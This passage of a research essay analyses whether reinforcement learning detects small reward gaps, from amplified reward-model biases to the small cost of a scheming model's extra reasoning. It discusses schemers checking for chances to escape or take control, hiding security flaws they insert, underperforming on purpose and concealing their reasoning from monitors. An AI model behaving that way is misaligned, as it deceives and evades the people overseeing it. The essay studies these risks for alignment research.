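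Kim and Choi provide better evidence that training can detect a preference separately from a trait that is easy to learn. In one set-up, the judge's total score favoured short lists, and the policy learned to write them. When the score was averaged over tokens instead, lists stayed close to their original length, and the policy moved only about a sixth as far in KL divergence. The shift towards the judge's favourite animal was still 37% as large as before, and it appeared in six of eight pairs of runs. The policy could therefore pick up the preference without moving to shorter lists.

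None of the quantities that Kim and Choi measured before training, including the size of the difference between the judges, reliably predicted how the effect built up across nine set-ups. So the experiment doesn't show that training amplifies larger gaps more than smaller ones.

### Biases that nobody noticed

Researchers usually look for the cause of a trait after it becomes conspicuous. OpenAI investigated goblins because mentions of them had increased, but no one investigates a word that a reward model slightly favours and the policy never learns to use more often. We therefore can't tell from the known cases how often training detects a small reward difference. If a reward model has 500 small biases and training amplifies 20 of them, the published examples may look the same as if it had only 20 and training amplified them all.

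Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit that found the reward model they used rewarded 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a stronger language model judged undesirable. These included triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials. The auditors caution that a policy won't necessarily learn such biases. A policy that put three spaces between all its words would be easy to spot, so this is probably a bias that policies usually don't learn.

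The selection effect also weakens the case that training mainly amplifies traits that are easy for a model to produce. People readily notice long answers or a repeated word, but they need a careful test to notice that a model mentions correct exceptions slightly more often. Developers would probably call that change an improvement, not a bias. Even if training amplified easy and difficult traits equally, the list of known biases would consist mostly of easy ones.

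Experiments in which researchers choose the traits before training avoid much of this problem, because they also record failures. Policies exploited a loophole in only 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs, and Kim and Choi established a shift in 17 of 46 set-ups. To study ordinary reward models in the same way, researchers would have to list the reward gaps before training the policy, then report the results for every trait, including those that didn't change.

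### How far the two readings compete

Some of what the cheapness reading predicts follows from the statistics of detection, which make gaps in rare traits harder to find. If a trait matters on a share c of prompts, and the policy can recognise those prompts, the smallest gap that reaches twice its standard error after n responses is about

$$\delta_{\min} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,c\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 12,800 responses, the smallest detectable reward gap is 0.035σ for a trait that appears in half of all responses and matters on every prompt. It rises to 0.18σ for a trait in 1% of responses, and to about 1.3σ if that rare trait also matters on only 2% of prompts. These figures are consistent with the view that training detects small gaps. Training can detect smaller gaps for some traits than for others, and base rate and coverage explain part of the difference.

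Skill is harder to include in this formula. Suppose a successful attempt at a trait raises the reward by δ, a failed attempt lowers it by ℓ, and the policy succeeds with probability s. The average gain from attempting it is

$$s\delta - (1-s)\ell$$

With δ = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.05, a policy that always succeeds gains 0.1 from each attempt. One that succeeds half the time gains 0.025 on average, and training needs about 16 times as many responses to detect this smaller gain. One that succeeds 30% of the time loses 0.005 on average, so training makes it attempt the trait less often, even though the reward model scores the trait higher when it is done correctly. A small reward for correct exceptions could therefore teach a weak model to stop mentioning exceptions.

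The two readings still differ on what happens when the average gain from attempting a trait is positive and large enough to detect. An update makes the particular words of a successful response more likely. Those words also work on the next prompt if the trait is easy, such as an opening phrase, but they may be useless if it is difficult, and the policy then has to learn the ability behind them. Having to learn that ability could just slow learning, as the resolution reading implies, or usually prevent it.

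### An experiment with matched traits

To test whether the exploited biases are simply the easy ones, researchers could add reward bonuses of known size for traits that have the same base rate but need different amounts of skill. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but their easy trait was rarer than correct answers and its reward was large in most runs.

One suitable pair would be an opening phrase that the base policy uses in about 10% of its answers and a total word count ending in 7, which also happens about 10% of the time by chance. A computer can check both, and neither has much to do with answer quality. The policy can produce the phrase with a single choice at the start, but it has to plan or keep count to control the final digit of the word count.

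The traits must be equally common on each prompt, not just on average. If a trait appears in every response to 10% of prompts and in no response to the others, its average base rate is 10%, but no prompt has responses both with and without it for training to compare. Factual knowledge often has this pattern, so it would be a poor choice for the difficult trait.

If 10% of 50,000 responses have a trait, a reward gap of about 0.03 standard deviations between responses with and without it is twice its standard error. The researchers could therefore test bonuses of 0, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 standard deviation of reward, with several runs at each size. They would need to keep the ordinary reward for good answers, or the policy could earn the word-count bonus by giving the same 17-word reply to every prompt. They could test coverage separately with a third trait, by rewarding a different opening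 phrase for each topic.

If both traits increased at similar bonus sizes, the experiment would support the view that reinforcement learning detects small reward differences. If the phrase spread at 0.1σ but the word count changed only at 1σ, even in much longer runs, it would support the view that training exploits the biases that are easiest to learn. If the word count didn't change at any bonus size, the policy might be unable to learn to count its words, and the researchers would need an easier skill to test whether training can detect the reward.

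## Would a small cost of extra reasoning be detected in the same way?

Answers grew longer in training because the reward model scored long answers much higher than short answers to the same prompt. The extra reasoning that scheming requires may lower reward by far less than this difference, and some of it may not lower reward at all. Whether training would remove this reasoning depends on whether it changes the model's output, how often it occurs and whether it ever helps.

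### Carlsmith's speed argument

Besides deciding to perform well in training, a schemer has to check for chances to escape or take control and, Carlsmith adds, tell them apart from traps set by its developers. It may also choose to work against its developers while they still control it, which Carlsmith calls early undermining. If it does this, for example by putting security flaws in code, it has to hide what it did.

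Carlsmith finds it plausible that deciding to perform well is easy for a capable model, less plausible that the checks are, and least plausible that early undermining is. A closely monitored model has to be very sure before it acts, and the effort it spends on checking can't go to the task. Early undermining puts the model at the greatest disadvantage, because doing a task badly on purpose also gives up reward.

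Extra reasoning could put schemers at a disadvantage by lowering their reward. Gradient descent might also favour models that compute less, even when they earn the same reward. Amplified biases come from differences in reward, so they provide no evidence about whether gradient descent favours less computation when reward is equal.

Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1% comes from a hypothetical network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the decision to perform well takes at least ten steps, and the model does no work towards earning reward until it finishes them, the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation. Carlsmith calls this calculation "very initial and hazy". It leaves out the checks for opportunities, and it may not apply to a model that works on the task while deciding or remembers its earlier decision.

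Scheming may also have an advantage, because many goals can lead a model to scheme and training can settle on one that is simple to represent. But Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal saves at most about 0.0001% of the parameters, and so guesses that the extra reasoning matters more. Both effects could still be too small to matter compared with other influences on training, such as how much room the model has for written reasoning or how early its developers stop. Carlsmith uses the word "slack" for how loosely training optimises a model.

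### The analogy with length

For the growth in answer length to be a good guide to a small cost of scheming, four things must be true:

1. Extra reasoning lowers expected reward.
2. The policy's responses to the same prompt differ in how much extra reasoning they contain.
3. Extra reasoning lowers reward on most tasks, instead of helping on some and hurting on others.
4. The policy can easily do less of it.

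Length on WebGPT met the equivalent of all four conditions, but scheming might not meet any of them. Which conditions it meets depends on whether the model writes its reasoning down or does the computation inside its network.

### When written reasoning costs nothing

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning varies between samples, so training can make some thoughts more or less likely. But if reward depends only on the final answer, an unnecessary thought doesn't lower the reward unless it makes the answer worse or uses up the token limit.

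*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much written reasoning models need. The researchers took 1,880 correct solutions to maths problems, cut the reasoning off after each step in turn, and made the model answer immediately. On average, the last 61–93% of steps were unnecessary, depending on the model and problem set. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough for at least half of the solutions. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to rewards that ignore length, and prove that under such rewards no finite expected amount of reasoning is optimal.

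*CLORE* (2026) also points out that rewarding correct answers can leave redundant reasoning in place. On some tasks in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the model's answers. If a scheming thought made no difference to the answer, it would make no difference to the reward, and training would have nothing to detect.

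Some of the redundant steps may still have been useful. Zhai and colleagues looked only at correct solutions, and a check that is unnecessary in one attempt may catch a mistake in another.

Developers can also penalise length, as Zhai and colleagues recommend, so that extra reasoning lowers the reward. Suppose a scheming thought takes 50 tokens and appears in 1% of responses, and response lengths have a standard deviation of 500 tokens. When every response to a prompt is correct, their rewards differ only by the length penalty, so the thought lowers the reward by 0.1 standard deviations. Training would need about 40,000 such responses to detect that difference.

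### Computation inside the network

Internal computation that leaves the output unchanged creates no reward gap, because the response is the same with or without it.

Carlsmith's 0.1% estimate is about computation that replaces useful work and so could make the output worse. Training can't detect the effect by comparing samples in the usual way, because the network does the same computation whenever it processes the same text. But the gradient depends on how each parameter affects the probability of rewarded words, so it can still weaken an internal computation that makes those words less likely.

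Readers of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motivations training favours, discussed whether training could favour faster reasoning for reasons other than reward. One argued that slow reasoning puts a model at a disadvantage only if it lowers reward. A reply pointed out that the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a network can perform per token, and that gradient descent may also favour shorter sequences of steps. If it does, training could remove some scheming computation without detecting any difference in reward.

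### A scheming thought in 1% of samples

Suppose a policy writes a scheming thought in 1% of its responses, and the thought lowers its chance of completing a task from 50% to 49.9%. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the standard deviation of reward is 0.5. Suppose also that the cost is the same on every task and that the policy has one general tendency to write the thought, so training can pool evidence from all tasks. The signal-and-noise formula then gives the number of responses needed for the gap to reach twice its standard error:

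$$n = \frac{4\sigma^2}{\delta^2\,p(1-p)} = \frac{4 \times 0.5^2}{0.001^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 101 \text{ million}$$

The table compares this with length on WebGPT. Answers above the median length count as long, and the comparison assumes that length and reward are normally distributed.

| Trait | Share of responses | Reward gap in standard deviations | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
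| Long answer, with the reward model's correlation of 0.72 | 50% | 1.15 | 8 |
| Long answer, with the correlation of 0.18 in the raters' choices | 50% | 0.29 | 190 |
| Scheming thought that costs 1 percentage point | 1% | 0.02 | 1 million |
| Scheming thought that costs 0.1 points | 1% | 0.002 | 101 million |
| The same thought, more common | 50% | 0.002 | 4 million |
| The same thought, almost universal | 99.99% | 0.002 | 10 billion |

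Even the raters' weak preference for length would be about half a million times easier to detect than the scheming thought in the original example. The last row may be the most realistic for a committed schemer, which would have the thought in nearly every response. Training would then have almost no responses without the thought for comparison.

A very large training run could reach 101 million responses. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning that generated over 100 million. But in a run of 12,800 responses, about the size of the length experiments, the standard error would be 44 times the gap.

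Even if training detected the cost, it would remove the thought slowly. If training kept only the successful responses, the thought's frequency would fall from 1% to 0.998% in one round. Halving the frequency would take about 350 rounds, with harder tasks each time to bring the success rate back to 50%. A KL penalty would limit the change further. With λ = 0.04, even the optimal policy under this penalty would include the thought in 0.975% of its responses.

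The example may also overstate the drop in success rate, because a thought that uses 0.1% of the computation needn't lower success by 0.1 percentage points. If doubling the model's computation raised its success rate by 5 points, losing 0.1% of the computation would lower the rate by only about 0.007 points. Training would then need about 19 billion responses to detect a thought that appears in 1% of them.

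Reflection AI uses a similar formula to predict how behaviours change during training. The log-odds of a behaviour change at the rate

$$2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

Here g is the reward gap in standard deviations within a group of responses to the same prompt, and κη is a constant for the training method. By this formula, the log-odds of a long WebGPT answer would initially change about 14,500 times as fast as those of the scheming thought. Reflection fitted the constant to one run and measured g and p before reinforcement learning began. The formula then correctly predicted whether unwanted behaviours would become more or less common under different reward functions.

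That success doesn't show that developers could predict what happens to a behaviour that lowers reward very slightly. Reflection measured g from a few dozen groups of responses. Fifty groups of 16 would contain only about eight scheming thoughts, and the standard error of the estimated gap would be nearly 180 times the gap.

### When extra reasoning helps

These calculations assume that the extra reasoning always lowers reward, but some of it may help. A schemer has to think about how its developers evaluate it before deciding to perform well, and this thinking can also reveal what earns a high score.

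OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked this kind of reasoning in o3 during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across a set of alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight also became more common, in these tests and in hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because the amount of reasoning stayed about the same in one test.

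OpenAI suggests that reasoning about oversight may be broadly useful for earning reward. The measurements don't establish this, and a model can think about its grader without scheming. But the measurements weaken the assumption that training removes reasoning that isn't part of the task.

A benefit on a few tasks can outweigh a small harm on all the others. Suppose a kind of reasoning lowers the success rate by 0.1 percentage points on 90% of tasks and raises it by 2 points on the rest. On average it raises the success rate by 0.11 points, so a policy with the same tendency to use it on every task would learn to use it more.

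Something similar happened when Reflection trained a model on tasks that required asking a simulated user for missing information. The model began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations, and Reflection had to add penalties to reduce this. A scheming thought could also spread without helping, if it tended to occur in careful reasoning that earned more reward.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* assumes that reasoning about reward is always useful and leaves out penalties for long reasoning. If such reasoning had a downside, the outcome would depend on how often it helps and how much effort it takes away from the task.

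### Removing the thought without removing the goal

Leaving out a written thought takes little skill. If the thought appears in 1% of responses, removing it requires a KL divergence of only 0.01. If it appears in 99% of responses, reducing it to 1% requires about 4.5. With λ = 0.04, this second change would add 0.18 to the penalty and gain about 0.001 in reward.

A model that stops writing the thought may still be a schemer. Carlsmith notes that a model could store the conclusion that it should do well in training instead of working this out every time. It might still have to check repeatedly for a chance to escape. Training could therefore remove most of the reasoning spent on the decision while leaving the long-term goal in place.

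Training might instead remove a schemer's long-term goal but keep its conclusion that it should pursue reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a schemer needs extra machinery to remember that reward is only a means to that goal. If the model never uses this machinery during training, the machinery may degrade, leaving a model that pursues reward for its own sake. This would make scheming less likely without requiring training to detect a small reward gap.

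A trained model's written reasoning may not show which of these happened. In one of OpenAI's tests, the share of responses with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% before alignment training to 2.7% in the released o3. In another, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI says the large fall could mean the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons, or that it had stopped writing such thoughts down.

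### How strongly training selects

*The behavioral selection model* acknowledges that scheming may be slower than pursuing reward directly, but argues that schemers could use the same fast habits as other models for most of their work. It treats reward as an important influence on a model's motivations, but doesn't expect training to optimise behaviour "arbitrarily hard". For example, many current models probably finish training without discovering ways to cheat that would have earned more reward.

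Amplified biases are better evidence about scheming that lowers reward by a larger, more consistent amount. If a schemer deliberately did worse on some tasks, lowering its success rate by 5 percentage points in 1% of its responses, training could detect the difference after about 40,000 responses. Longer runs would also make smaller reductions easier to detect. After a billion responses, the gap in the original example would be about six times its standard error.

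Developers could also put scheming models at a greater disadvantage. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, limiting their computation, requiring them to plan in writing that people can read, and making traps harder to distinguish from real opportunities. But these measures could make the models less useful, and penalizing written reasoning could teach a model to do more of its reasoning inside the network.
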